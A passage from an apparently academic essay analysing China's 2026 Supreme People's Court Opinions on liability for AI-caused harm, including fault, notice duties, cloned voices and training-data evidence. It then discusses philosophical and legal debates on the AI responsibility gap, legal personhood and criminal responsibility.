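Under Article 3, courts must apply the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165, paragraph 1, of the Civil Code unless a statute clearly provides for strict liability or presumed fault. The Code already required this, so the article is useful mainly because it stops judges from improvising a stricter rule for AI. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, reads the article as a rejection of easy resort to strict liability in the commentary *规则转译* (2026). According to Zhao, the court said it wanted to avoid excessive liability while the technology and the industry are at an early stage. That is a reason to protect companies, but it doesn't settle who should bear the losses in the meantime.

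The statutory exceptions still apply. A company that mishandles personal information must prove that it was not at fault, and the maker of a defective product is liable however careful it was. A separate article covers AI products. Sun Haoliang says it is meant for physical products such as self-driving cars, and that courts should judge their defects by the product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user has. Sun contrasts them with generative AI, which mainly outputs information and does not directly injure anyone's body.

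This is close to the Hangzhou Internet Court's reasoning in the false campus case. That reasoning works for a false description of a university, but less well for a wrong dose from a medical chatbot, where the only step between the information and the injury is a parent's decision to trust the chatbot.

### The factors for judging fault

Article 3 also lists what judges should weigh when deciding whether, and how far, someone was at fault. The article does not rank these factors, and it leaves judges to work out whether each one counts for or against a finding of fault.

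The care required depends on the setting. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines calls for more care than one that writes poems. Article 2 also asks courts to distinguish specialised models from general ones, and open models from closed ones, because they differ in how far their risks spread and in who can control them.

An AI system's autonomy can count for or against its provider. Suppose an office program drafts emails for the user to read and send. If a draft falsely accuses a supplier of fraud, the user has a chance to stop it. A more autonomous version sends the emails itself. Its provider could argue that greater autonomy makes the provider less at fault, because it neither chose nor saw the words. The supplier could reply that the provider removed the only human check and should have replaced it, for instance by having the program ask the user to confirm any message that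 accuses someone of wrongdoing.

The supplier has the better argument because the provider decided how much autonomy to give the program. Autonomy is a more convincing excuse for the user, who had less control over each email. But the wording of Article 3 does not rule out the provider's reading, and courts may disagree about it.

Transparency in Article 3 covers both the technology and information about it. Being open usually helps a provider, because users who are told what a system does badly can protect themselves, and a user who ignores a clear explanation is more at fault. Hiding a known weakness should count against the provider. Responsibility is harder to judge when nobody can explain how a model works. The provider might say that it could not have found the fault, but a court could answer that a company unable to explain its model has all the more reason to test it.

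Greater potential risk calls for greater precautions, but not for unlimited ones. American lawyers sometimes express this idea with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a wrong refund deadline in one answer in 1,000, and each error costs a customer 200 yuan on average. The expected loss is 0.2 yuan per answer. If checking each date against the shop's official list costs 0.05 yuan and catches nine errors in ten, it prevents losses of 0.18 yuan, so a careful shop would check. Article 3 does not require this calculation, and it would be hard to price a reputation or a child's health. But under the article, the judge must weigh similar factors: the risk, how many people it affects, and what could have reduced it.

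The scope of the impact is ambiguous for generative AI, because a popular chatbot can make the same kind of mistake with millions of people while each false answer may reach only one reader. Xu Wei argued for low damages because the audience is small. The small audience is a weaker argument against finding fault, since a single precaution can protect all users at once.

Preventive measures are the factor companies can control most. Good testing, filters and complaint handling reduce fault, and leaving out an easy safeguard increases it. Article 3 also mentions what was technically possible, which may be a stricter standard than the Hangzhou court's test of whether the provider used measures common in the industry. If a safeguard worked well but few companies had adopted it, a claimant can now argue that the provider should have used it. The same wording protects a provider if no known method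 would have worked. Zhou Guangquan proposes a similar test for criminal negligence, based on whether a system's designers had prepared a reasonable and systematic plan against its risks, given the technology of the time.

The last factor is the ability to foresee and control the harm. Zhao's English summary refers to the ability of the parties in general, but the Chinese text refers specifically to the AI's user. A user who asks an image generator for a fake nude of a colleague can easily foresee and prevent the harm, which points to serious fault. It is harder to do either for a user who asks an honest question about a colleague and receives a false answer.

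Despite the difference in wording, courts can still consider foreseeability, because the list ends with "and other factors" and foreseeability is also part of fault. But a provider cannot cite Article 3 to support the defence that its hallucinations were unforeseeable, a defence the Nanjing courts had already rejected in the Baidu case.

Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, generally welcomes the Opinions in the newspaper article *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026) but finds the standard of fault hard to apply. The criticism is fair, because two judges could consider all the same factors in the email case and reach opposite results without either misreading the provision.

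### Notice to providers and deliberate misuse

Article 7 applies when generated content violates someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights. The victim can notify the provider, giving preliminary evidence and their real identity. If the provider does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping its system from generating the content, it is liable for the damage. The user who lost a refund cannot use this rule, since losing money does not violate a personality right.

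The court's officials borrowed the idea from the safe harbour for online platforms. Si Yanli, deputy head of the Research Office, explained that providers cannot easily foresee what users will enter or review every result, but can act once a victim has told them about infringing content (Lv, 2026, *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*). Article 7 requires them to stop generating that content, which also addresses a problem in the Ultraman cases, where deleting one picture would not have prevented another from being generated.

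Liability for harm that occurs before the notice is less clear. In the earlier example, a chatbot falsely said that the dentist Lin had been convicted of insurance fraud. Three patients cancelled, Lin complained, and the provider blocked the answer the next day. Lv's summary suggests that a provider that removes content promptly after a notice can avoid paying compensation. On that reading, Lin would recover nothing for the three cancellations, even if the provider had released the chatbot without testing it.

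But Article 3 applies the fault rule to AI torts generally, and its factor on preventive measures would hardly matter in reputation cases if courts considered only what happened after the notice. It makes more sense to treat ignoring a notice as one way of being at fault, and to let Lin try to prove fault in another way.

The adjudication committee's comments partly support this reading. Jiang Peishan reports that the committee would not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code, under which an online service is liable if it knew or should have known of an infringement and did nothing. Chinese lawyers call this the red flag rule because it applies when the infringement is obvious. The Opinions contain no separate article on the rule, and the legislature wrote Article 1197 for infringements by users. A court would have to interpret Article 1197 broadly to cover a hallucination that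 no user had asked for.

Article 7 is also vague about how much a provider must pay if it ignores a notice. Under Article 1195 of the Code, a platform shares liability only for the damage its delay added. Article 7 has no such limit when a model produces the content by itself. Lin could argue that the provider should pay for all three patients if it ignored the complaint, while the provider could argue that a rule borrowed from Article 1195 should keep that limit.

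Users who maliciously induce a system to produce infringing content, for example by entering prompts designed to make it call a neighbour a thief, are liable for the harm. If the provider then ignores a notice, the victim can claim against both the user and the provider. The necessary measures include blocking the prompts. The rule does not apply to the patient who asked about Lin in good faith and posted the answer in a chat group, so Lin would have to prove that this patient was careless.

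### Cloned likenesses and injunctions

Article 4 makes it an infringement to generate a recognisable digital image of someone without consent and use and publish it, unless another law allows this. For voices, making a recognisable imitation from someone's recordings seems to be enough, even if nobody publishes it. A person who operates a digital replica to make false statements can also be liable for harming the reputation of the person depicted or someone else.

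The voice rule in Article 4 covers a synthetic voice built from the claimant's own recordings, so it fits Yin's case in Beijing, where the software company admitted using Yin's recordings. The actor in Chengdu would still have had to establish the source of the voice or rely on the Code's general protection, because the company in that case said it had trained on other data. Article 4 also leaves open whether recognition within a profession is enough, so it does not resolve the two courts' disagreement about who has to recognise the voice.

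Victims of cloning often need a quick remedy more than money. Article 8 explains how courts should use the injunctions that the Civil Code already provides for personality rights. Si gave the example of someone whose face appears in a fabricated sexual video. The court can order the user to stop if the victim has evidence that the harm will be hard to repair without quick action. It can also order online platforms and AI providers to take measures, which helps when the user is anonymous. Shen Weixing adds that an injunction may not go further than necessary. A court should therefore prefer blocking one person's face to shutting down a whole image generator.

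### Training records in copyright cases

The copyright rules give claimants more help with evidence than the general rules do. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (Liu Yan, 2026) reports an explanation of them by Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division. A copyright owner who sues a developer or provider must produce initial evidence, including evidence that the AI generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must provide evidence about where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works, and may also have to supply a scientific explanation.

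Li Jian justifies the new rule by saying that AI systems are complex and opaque, and that outsiders cannot get this evidence. In the Guangzhou Ultraman case, the court could presume that the system had access to the character because Ultraman is famous. An unknown illustrator could not rely on fame, but under the new rule, a close match between an illustration and a generated picture should be enough to make the developer show what it trained on.

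The rule is less useful against a company like Tab, which rents a model and has no training records. The illustrator would need to sue the developer as well, or persuade the court to obtain the developer's records.

Records also cannot establish liability by themselves. *以人为本智能向善* (People's Court Daily, 2026) lists the factors the court has to consider: the type of service, the source of the data, each party's part in producing the content, the measures it took and what it earned. These factors resemble those Yang and colleagues proposed for dividing duties along a chain of companies. No party can escape liability just because a machine produced the picture.

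Outside copyright, claimants depend on a more general rule about withheld evidence. If a party refuses without good reason to produce documents or electronic data it holds, the court may, but need not, accept the other side's claim that the evidence would have hurt the refusing party's case. In the Beijing News commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, Cheng Zijiao (2026) calls unequal access to evidence the biggest problem in AI disputes and thinks the value of this rule will depend on how firmly courts use it.

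### Which scholarly positions prevailed, and what the court left open

The Opinions are consistent with the views of some Chinese scholars and conflict with those of others. Jiang Peishan's account of the drafting names no individual scholars, so a similarity between the Opinions and a particular article does not show that the article influenced the text.

On the basis of liability, the opinions match the position of Wu and Wang Liming. *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* (Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng, 2020) took the opposite position, proposing that the legislature make AI designers strictly liable and require the defence to disprove design defects. The opinions also did not adopt Xu Wei's 2024 argument for strict liability, but Xu's view that a notice can require a provider to prevent future output is now the rule for personality rights. Cheng Xiao had opposed applying the notice rule to such output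 on the ground that a model's words are the provider's own.

Article 3 keeps the existing presumption of fault where a provider handles personal information, so the law matches Zhu's proposal for presumed fault in those cases. The court also made risk one of the factors in deciding fault, but did not adopt the tiers of liability that Xu Rongling criticised.

The opinions are favourable to open-source developers. If someone supplies free, open-source code modules and has publicly explained their functions and safety risks, a court may find that person not liable. Version 3.0 of the Model Law contains almost the same exemption, but under it the developer "shall not" be liable. Shen Weixing defends the exemption because the developer charges nothing and cannot control what others do with the code. Neither this argument nor Han Xuzhi's similar defence of the Scholars' Proposal excuses serious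 flaws in the code itself, and the word "may" lets a judge hold the developer liable for them. For anything larger than a code module, courts must weigh the licence, the safety measures and the disclosures. Fang Jianzhong finds the limits of the exemptions for both open and closed models unclear.

The court left two copyright questions unanswered because, Li Jian said, opinions differed widely during drafting. One is whether AI-generated content can be protected by copyright. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion because the user had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. A court in Zhangjiagang later refused to protect pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the person who made them could not show a sufficient creative contribution. Both courts looked for human creativity but had no national standard for how much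 is enough.

The other question the Opinions leave open is whether a developer may train a model on protected works without permission. This gap limits what the rule on training records can achieve. The records may prove that a developer copied an illustrator's whole portfolio into its training data, but the Opinions give the judge no rule for deciding whether that copying was unlawful. The Scholars' Proposal by Zhang and colleagues would have answered both questions by allowing training on protected works in most cases and protecting content that people create with AI's help. The court plans to offer guidance through selected cases and answers to judges' questions until it is ready to write a rule.

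### What Lin would still have to prove

Lin's case shows how far the Opinions help a victim seeking compensation. Lin can easily show that the statement is false and that a patient read it. But to recover for the three patients who cancelled before the complaint, Lin must also prove that the provider was careless. Lin might argue that the provider never tested its system with questions about named people, or that it ignored similar complaints from others.

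The rule on withheld evidence gives Lin only limited help. Lin can ask for test results and complaint records, but must know enough to ask for the right ones. If the provider never tested its chatbot, it has no results to withhold, although a judge could treat the lack of testing as carelessness. Lin must then show that proper testing or a filter would probably have prevented this answer, and that the answer made the patients leave. If the court accepted that the provider had mishandled Lin's personal information, the provider would have to prove that it was not at fault, but Lin would still have to prove the rest.

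The European Commission's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have kept fault liability too, but would have made parts of such a claim easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those for screening job applicants. The claimant would first have had to show that the claim was plausible and make reasonable efforts to get the evidence directly. If a company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

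The directive's presumption of causation also had conditions. A claimant had to prove that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and that the AI's output had caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach had influenced the output, if that was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could always try to rebut the presumption.

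An ordinary chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Lin would have received only part of this help.

| What Lin has to establish | Under the 2026 Opinions | Under the withdrawn directive |
|---|---|---|
| The provider was careless before the complaint | Lin must prove it, but the court may draw a conclusion from withheld records | Lin must prove it, without the disclosure rules for high-risk systems |
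| The carelessness led to the false answer | Lin must prove it | The court could presume it if proof was excessively difficult |
| The false answer drove the patients away | Lin must prove it | Lin must prove it |

The Commission withdrew the directive because it did not expect the EU's legislators to agree. A Chinese court cannot introduce the same legal presumption without a statute, but it can still infer causation from evidence. For example, an expert could test a saved version of the chatbot with and without the missing filter, though Lin would have to pay for the expert.

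## The responsibility gap in Chinese philosophy, and whether an AI can be responsible

Suppose the dentist Lin loses in court because the provider had tested its chatbot, filtered its output and handled complaints promptly. Many people would still feel that someone should be held responsible for the chatbot's false claim of a conviction. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for more than twenty years, and Chinese authors have contributed partly by asking what kind of thing an AI is.

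### Matthias's argument

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias published an article on machines that go on learning after their makers have sold them. It gave the responsibility gap its name, and its argument has roughly this form:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning machine changes its own settings as it works, so its maker and operator can neither control nor predict what it will do in a particular situation.
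3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for what it does in that situation.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr quotes Matthias's example of a lift that learns how people move around an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for that delay, because the lift had changed its own settings by then. The manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

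Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if one committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to blame the machine. In 2016 John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm that a robot caused but nobody deserves the punishment.

Löhr speaks of a responsibility gap only when nobody is responsible, not when the responsible person is unknown. If a provider deletes its logs, an employee may have been careless even though nobody can find out who it was. Missing records and secret training data make lawsuits harder to win, but they are not evidence of a gap.

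Matthias's argument also depends on how precisely someone must foresee the harm. Lin's provider could not predict that its model would invent a fraud conviction for Lin, but it knew that the model would invent some convictions. Courts rely on this more general foresight when they decide whether a company was careless, and Matthias's remark about warnings is compatible with it. The remaining gap consists of errors that occur even after everyone has taken reasonable care. It is smaller than Matthias suggests, but a chatbot with millions of users may produce such errors every day.

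The best-known supposed example of a responsibility gap is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber self-driving car hit in 2018. Some philosophers thought nobody was responsible, and others rejected that view. The human driver, whose job was to watch the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The case shows how easily people can overlook an ordinary human failure when a learning system is involved.

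### How Chinese philosophers respond

Cheng and Zhang (2025), who work at research institutes in Beijing, address Matthias's problem in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*. Their subject is embodied AI, meaning systems with a physical body, such as robots and self-driving cars. They agree that such a machine cannot be responsible, and they criticise researchers who would give it moral status because it behaves as a moral person would.

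One such approach is the "moral Turing test", in which people read answers to moral questions and try to tell which ones a machine wrote. In a recent experiment, participants sometimes rated a language model's answers as more virtuous than the human ones. Cheng and Zhang reply that a machine can imitate concern for others without having any. They also cite a study in which people blamed a robot when a joint task failed, and warn that blaming the robot hides the role of the designers, managers and regulators who made the relevant decisions.

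Their own account comes from phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience, and describes responsibility as developing in three stages. First, someone perceives the machine's behaviour as meaningful, for instance by seeing a fallen robot as struggling to get up. People then place the event in its context and ask who designed, sold, used and regulated the machine. Finally, a particular person or company recognises a demand to act, as when a carmaker recognises that it must compensate victims and correct its software. This idea of a demand comes from Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person's vulnerable face calls on us to respond before we have reasoned about it.

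Cheng and Zhang thus reject Matthias's starting point. For them, responsibility begins with someone's claim on us, and that claim remains even if the AI's maker lacked control over it.

This explains why people feel that Lin deserves a response, but it is less helpful in deciding who owes one. Feelings about machines are also unreliable. Cheng and Zhang note that people feel guilty when a robot begs them not to switch it off, although switching it off hurts nobody. A chatbot's false statement can provoke too little feeling, since the chatbot has no face and the statement may harm a stranger whom the user will never meet. The second stage has to correct for this. There, Cheng and Zhang ask whether the engineers could have foreseen what happened and whether the driver used the system properly, which are Matthias's questions again. If the answers clear everyone, the theory still requires a human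 to respond, but it does not specify which one.

The account is more useful before harm occurs. Cheng and Zhang want developers to anticipate risks, question their own assumptions, include the people a system may affect, and respond to what those people say. For example, a chatbot provider could ask people whom chatbots have defamed to help design its complaints process.

In *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能*, an article on whether an ethics of responsibility for AI is possible, Luo and Li (2026) give the machine a larger role. They build on the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that technologies shape what people notice and how they act. ChatGPT, for example, makes knowledge much easier to obtain, but Luo and Li cite research in which frequent users tended to accept its answers automatically. Driving software encourages people to follow traffic rules and discourages them from making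 their own decisions at the wheel.

Luo and Li describe three stages in AI's moral development. Weak AI follows rules that its designers wrote. Stronger AI, such as GPT-4 and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, becomes a "collaborative moral subject". Superintelligent AI would be a "quasi-subject" that might no longer follow human ethics. They see the beginnings of this last stage in the system that adjusts traffic lights in Hangzhou, which is an odd example. They admit that present systems are far from real moral subjects.

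Luo and Li base responsibility on AI's influence over people, not on any resemblance to a human mind, so the label matters less than it seems. They also argue that responsibility arises across a network of designers, users, technical systems and social institutions, rather than resting with one person in control, and that it covers the whole life of a system.

But influence and responsibility are different. A speed bump makes drivers slow down, but nobody credits it when a child crosses safely. Its influence gives engineers a reason to place it carefully. If responsibility belongs to a whole network, Lin also has no obvious person to approach. Luo and Li's own discussion of Tesla suggests a better answer. They complain that the company stresses the limits of its software after accidents, although the name "Autopilot" encourages drivers to relax. That is an argument for holding the company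 responsible for a choice it made.

Wang and Chen do not discuss Matthias, but their article bears on whether makers' lack of knowledge is unavoidable. They start from the principle of putting people first (以人为本) and treat the black box as a set of practices that companies can change. Companies could choose models that are easier to interpret, document their training data, show users how changing an input changes the result, and publish audit results. More harms would then be foreseeable. This is a good reply to a company that says it could not have known about a risk it never looked for, although these measures cannot remove all the unpredictability of a large language model. Wang and Chen also quote the political philosopher Wu Guanjun's remark that trust in language models is really a matter of trust between people.

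The clearest Marxist and humanist argument on whether generative AI can be a subject is in Li, Bai and Xiong (2025), *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*. The three, who work at Fudan University's institute of Marxist studies, take from Marx the view that a subject is a human being who understands and changes the world for a purpose. They argue that AI is a product of that activity and has no social relations of its own. They take from Kant the view that persons have dignity because they can give themselves moral laws and live by them. An AI system follows rules that come from its makers, so they conclude that it has no dignity and cannot be responsible.

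In their view, people are still responsible, because they created the system for a purpose and must answer for creating or using it. When many people contribute to a system, the causes of harm become harder to trace, but the responsibility does not disappear. If nobody can explain a harmful output, they would divide responsibility among the contributors according to their influence, or apply the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of strict responsibility, which does not depend on guilt. For the creators of AI, they therefore drop the condition that a responsible person must have controlled and foreseen the particular result.

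Li Ling and colleagues make a more convincing case for holding creators responsible than for denying that AI can be a subject. If only a human can be a subject by definition, AI is excluded automatically, and someone who disagrees will reject the definition. Kant wrote about rational beings, not only humans, so on his view a machine that could really reason about what it ought to do might be a person. Li Ling and colleagues say that even a future AI with self-awareness would remain a tool and would have to obey the laws for robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, but nothing in Kant supports that.

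They also write that generative AI only solves computational problems in closed settings and cannot set goals or plans for itself. That description is out of date, because AI agents now plan long tasks and carry them out on the open internet. It is harder to say whether an agent that chooses the steps towards a user's goal has a goal of its own.

Other Chinese authors are more willing to treat AI as a subject. Sun Kaiqi (2026) wants value alignment to be a balance between two subjects, human and AI, instead of a one-sided process in which humans align AI. Li Ling and colleagues would presumably say this confuses a person with a tool. Sun's view also carries a practical risk, because engineers who treat a model's bad behaviour as the other subject's contribution to a relationship may be slower to see it as their own failure in training.

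### Whether an AI could be a legal person

A legislature could in principle make an AI system a legal person even if philosophers still disagree about whether it has a mind. A company is a legal person that can own property and be a defendant, although it has no consciousness. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the EU never created that status.

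Several Chinese scholars have made similar proposals. According to Li Ling and colleagues, Yuan Zeng argued in 2017 for a limited legal personality, with registration and compulsory insurance so that someone would always be liable. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, an article on AI's status in civil law, finds no obstacle in principle to legal personality for AI. Insurance could provide a fund to compensate victims, as registered capital does for a company. But Shi does not think the change is urgent while existing law is adequate, and says the decision should depend on what serves human interests.

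Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, a polemic against much Chinese legal writing on AI, objects that the insurance money would still come from people, so the AI would not really bear liability. But a company's capital also comes from people, its shareholders. A better objection is that insurance can pay victims without creating a new legal person, as compulsory motor insurance does for people injured by cars. Lawmakers who want to help people like Lin can require chatbot providers to buy insurance.

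Liu Yanhong's argument is stronger on the other consequences of legal status. If an AI could own copyright, it is unclear whether it could sue a developer who took its work, whether the developer would need its consent to change its program, or whether the developer could still own it. A company's directors can decide for it whether to sue or consent. Someone would have to do the same for an AI, and if that person worked for the developer, the AI would not really be independent.

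Li Ling and colleagues fear that legal personality for AI would help companies avoid paying. In accidents with surgical robots, they say, staff may blame the device while the manufacturer relies on its disclaimers, and the patient struggles to recover anything from either. An AI defendant would give the staff and the manufacturer another party to blame. A company could also give the AI only the minimum insurance and keep the profits itself. They note that Google and Volvo had instead promised to accept liability for damage caused by their self-driving systems.

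For Chinese judges the question is closed for now, because the Supreme People's Court has refused to treat AI as a responsible party.

### Whether an AI could commit a crime

Criminal law raises a different problem, because punishment normally expresses blame as well as preventing harm. The best-known Chinese advocate of criminal responsibility for AI is Liu Xianquan of East China University of Political Science and Law. In an article translated into Japanese as *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, Liu divides history into a past of ordinary robots, a present of weak AI and a future of strong AI. In Liu's theory, a weak AI carries out a human's will, so any criminal responsibility belongs to humans. A strong AI could be an offender because it could act outside its program and of its own will. Liu has suggested punishing it by deleting its data, modifying its program or permanently destroying it.

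The theory would not hold today's chatbots criminally responsible. If a fraudster uses AI to clone a voice today, the fraudster commits the crime. Liu Xianquan's 2025 article on privacy, *人工智能时代公民隐私权的刑法保护*, still discusses generative AI under the heading of weak AI.

In *人工智能时代刑法归责的走向*, Chu Chencheng (2018) examines a gap in the law of criminal negligence. Chu thinks that as long as people use AI as a tool, courts can apply existing law, reading it broadly where necessary. The open question is what happens if machines become so autonomous that they are no longer under human control.

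Liu Yanhong calls the whole debate "anti-intellectual" (反智化), meaning that it offends common sense about human intelligence. The polemic does not name Liu Xianquan, but its attack on punishing AI plainly applies to theories like his. Liu Yanhong observes that repair shops delete data and replace programs every day without first convicting a phone of a crime, and that the only test of their work is whether it fixes the device. Liu Yanhong also argues that people fear prison and death because people suffer in body and mind, whereas a robot feels less than an ant does. Companies can commit crimes, but Liu Yanhong thinks this is no precedent for punishing AI, because people make a company's decisions.

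Liu Yanhong also accuses scholars of calling almost anything AI. One article discussed thefts from cash machines as a problem of the AI era, although China has had cash machines since 1987. Scholars have also cited a 2015 accident at a Volkswagen factory in Germany, which newspapers described as a robot killing a worker. Liu Yanhong considers it an industrial accident with an ordinary automatic machine. Chinese scholars also asked whether it would be murder to take apart Sophia, a talking robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in 2017. Liu Yanhong regards the citizenship as a publicity stunt that proves nothing about legal personality.

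The argument about punishment is hard to rebut for any existing AI system. Deleting or retraining a dangerous model may be sensible, but like recalling a car with bad brakes, it does not require a finding of guilt.

*The Flesh of Cost* (2026), a Chinese preprint, gives a further reason for doubt. It argues that AI cannot close the responsibility gap because people can pause it, copy it and restore an earlier version, so it never bears an irreversible cost. The preprint is wrong to describe AI's computation as thermodynamically reversible, since real computers turn electricity into heat and wear out. But its point about copies is sound, because a court that ordered a model destroyed would achieve little if the company kept a backup. This shows that punishing an AI would not work, but it does not show that the AI could not be responsible, since a murderer who is about to die may be beyond punishment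 and is still responsible.

Liu Yanhong's argument about the distant future is less convincing. Liu Yanhong argues that writing laws for strong AI now is pointless because, if it surpasses human intelligence, it will not accept laws written by humans. This objection assumes that the AI would have overwhelming power as well as a will of its own, but a machine with its own will could still depend on electricity and hardware that people control. Liu Xianquan's theory requires only that the machine have a will of its own.

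Some of the "false problems" have also turned out to be real. Liu Yanhong counted copyright in AI-generated content among them, because a machine does not create in the human sense, but Chinese courts have since had to decide such claims. Those courts still looked for a human's creative contribution, as Liu Yanhong's reasoning implies they should. Liu Yanhong was also right in the polemic's main conclusion, that AI had not overturned the basic doctrines of law and that the real task was to work out how technology changes people's own duties of care. Courts have been doing this in the cases on hallucinations.

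Other scholars also deny that AI can be criminally responsible, but for different reasons. Feng Wenjie and Li Yongsheng (2020), in *AI刑事责任主体否定论的法理与哲理证成*, connect this denial to the question of what a human is. Zhen Hang (2024), in *人工智能刑法"主体性"否定*, warns that criminal law theory cannot settle the matter alone without arguing in a circle. For instance, if crime is defined as a human act, machines cannot commit one by definition. Zhen turns to a model from cognitive science that divides cognition into five levels, and argues that AI merely simulates human cognition at the lower ones. An advantage of this approach is that evidence could change the answer, though the answer may therefore need revision as AI systems change.

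### Too many responsible people

In Germany, Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* denies that there is a gap and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it harmed. In his view, someone is answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

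Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has done nothing wrong runs over a child. Most people would find the driver callous if he shrugged and called it bad luck. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, though he does not have to be able to explain every detail. Kiener distinguishes this duty from strict liability in law, because an answerable person who was careful can say so and may then owe nothing more.

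AI puts more people in the driver's position. Kiener imagines that Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for safe conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and Kiener assumes that neither person was to blame. Even so, both must answer for the whole crash. If testers, interface designers and safety consultants also contribute, more people must answer and none are excused. An engineer whose backup system would have failed, but was never used, is not answerable because the system played no part in causing the crash.

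Kiener therefore drops the first step of Matthias's argument, at least for answerability, since Carol did not need to foresee or control this particular crash to be answerable for it. He finds a practical dilemma instead. Questioning everyone who contributed is impossible, but questioning only a few seems arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for someone in a suitable position to take responsibility voluntarily, which gives others permission to direct their questions to that person.

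The dilemma looks less serious in practice than Kiener suggests. He accepts that people can be responsible to different degrees and that it may be right to approach the most responsible first. The law does something similar by focusing on who had the most control. In Lin's case, that would normally be the provider, which can explain how the answer arose, as far as anyone knows, as well as how many users saw it and what has changed since. Lin might value this explanation even after losing in court.

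But giving Lin an account does not compensate for three lost patients. Kiener replies that people who still see a gap must explain why anyone would need blame or punishment once everyone involved answers for their part. That is a fair challenge to Danaher's worry about retribution, but it does not settle the question of compensation. A hundred people could be answerable to Lin in Kiener's sense without any of them owing money. Insurance or strict liability could provide the money without blaming anyone, so an abundance of moral responsibility does not remove the case for changing the law.

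Others deny that AI creates a new problem. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older questions. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that no single person seems responsible for it. The other is whether a group can be responsible as a group. Li Ling and colleagues' conclusion about long chains of contributors is similar, though they reach it through Kant and Marx.

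An Iranian article, *شکاف مسئولیت در هوش مصنوعی*, argues that societies have closed earlier responsibility gaps by revising what people in particular social roles must answer for, and can do the same with AI. A hospital, for example, could put one doctor in charge of its diagnostic software and make that doctor answerable for its mistakes. This is fairer than choosing someone after a mistake, provided the doctor also has the power to stop using the software, because otherwise the doctor would only be someone to blame.

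### A chatbot's promise to pay

These replies all concern harm, but Löhr, who teaches in Amsterdam, describes a gap that can arise even when nobody is harmed. It involves speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as promising, ordering or asserting. These acts create obligations towards particular people. If Ana promises to mow Ben's lawn and forgets, Ben can complain in a way that a stranger cannot. When a chatbot produces the words of a promise, the user seems to gain the same right to complain, but it is unclear against whom.

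In the false campus case, the app told Liang that he would receive 100,000 yuan if its information was wrong. The company is the obvious candidate for having made that promise. Several philosophers treat chatbots this way, as proxies through which a person or company speaks. Löhr accepts this view for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology.

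Löhr thinks the proxy account fails for more advanced assistants that keep learning from their owners. In one of his examples, an imaginary future Alexa agrees to turn the oven on at six and does not. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the assistant is still learning its owner's habits, as the manual said it would. Amazon did not agree to turn the oven on and could not have predicted the failure, so Löhr concludes that the broken commitment is not Amazon's. But Alexa does not seem capable of having obligations either.

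This leaves people with a dilemma. They could extend the idea of responsibility to cover some chatbots, or they could deny that chatbots really assert or promise anything. Löhr argues that the second choice leaves people with no words for what happens in these conversations. He prefers to extend the idea of responsibility.

The Hangzhou Internet Court considered the same candidates when it looked for a declaration of intent. In Löhr's terms, it rejected both the chatbot and the proxy as promisors, so the chatbot's words did not legally count as anyone's declaration.

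Löhr's argument for a gap does not fully fit Liang's app. Amazon loses control of the imaginary Alexa because it changes in its owner's home. A general-purpose chatbot does not normally change like this between versions, so its company keeps much more control. The company could test whether the model offers users money and train it not to, so the company is responsible for letting the model make such offers, even if it never promised Liang anything.

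Löhr also exaggerates the lack of words. People say that a navigation system "tells" them to turn left without thinking it owes them an apology if the road is closed. Löhr mentions the philosopher Fintan Mallory's proposal to treat chatbots' speech as make-believe. When an actor on stage promises another character a fortune, the audience understands the words, but nobody owes any money. Make-believe is a plausible way to understand an app's offer to pay 100,000 yuan for its own mistake, but a poor way to understand an answer about a refund deadline, because the user asked a real question and will act on the reply.

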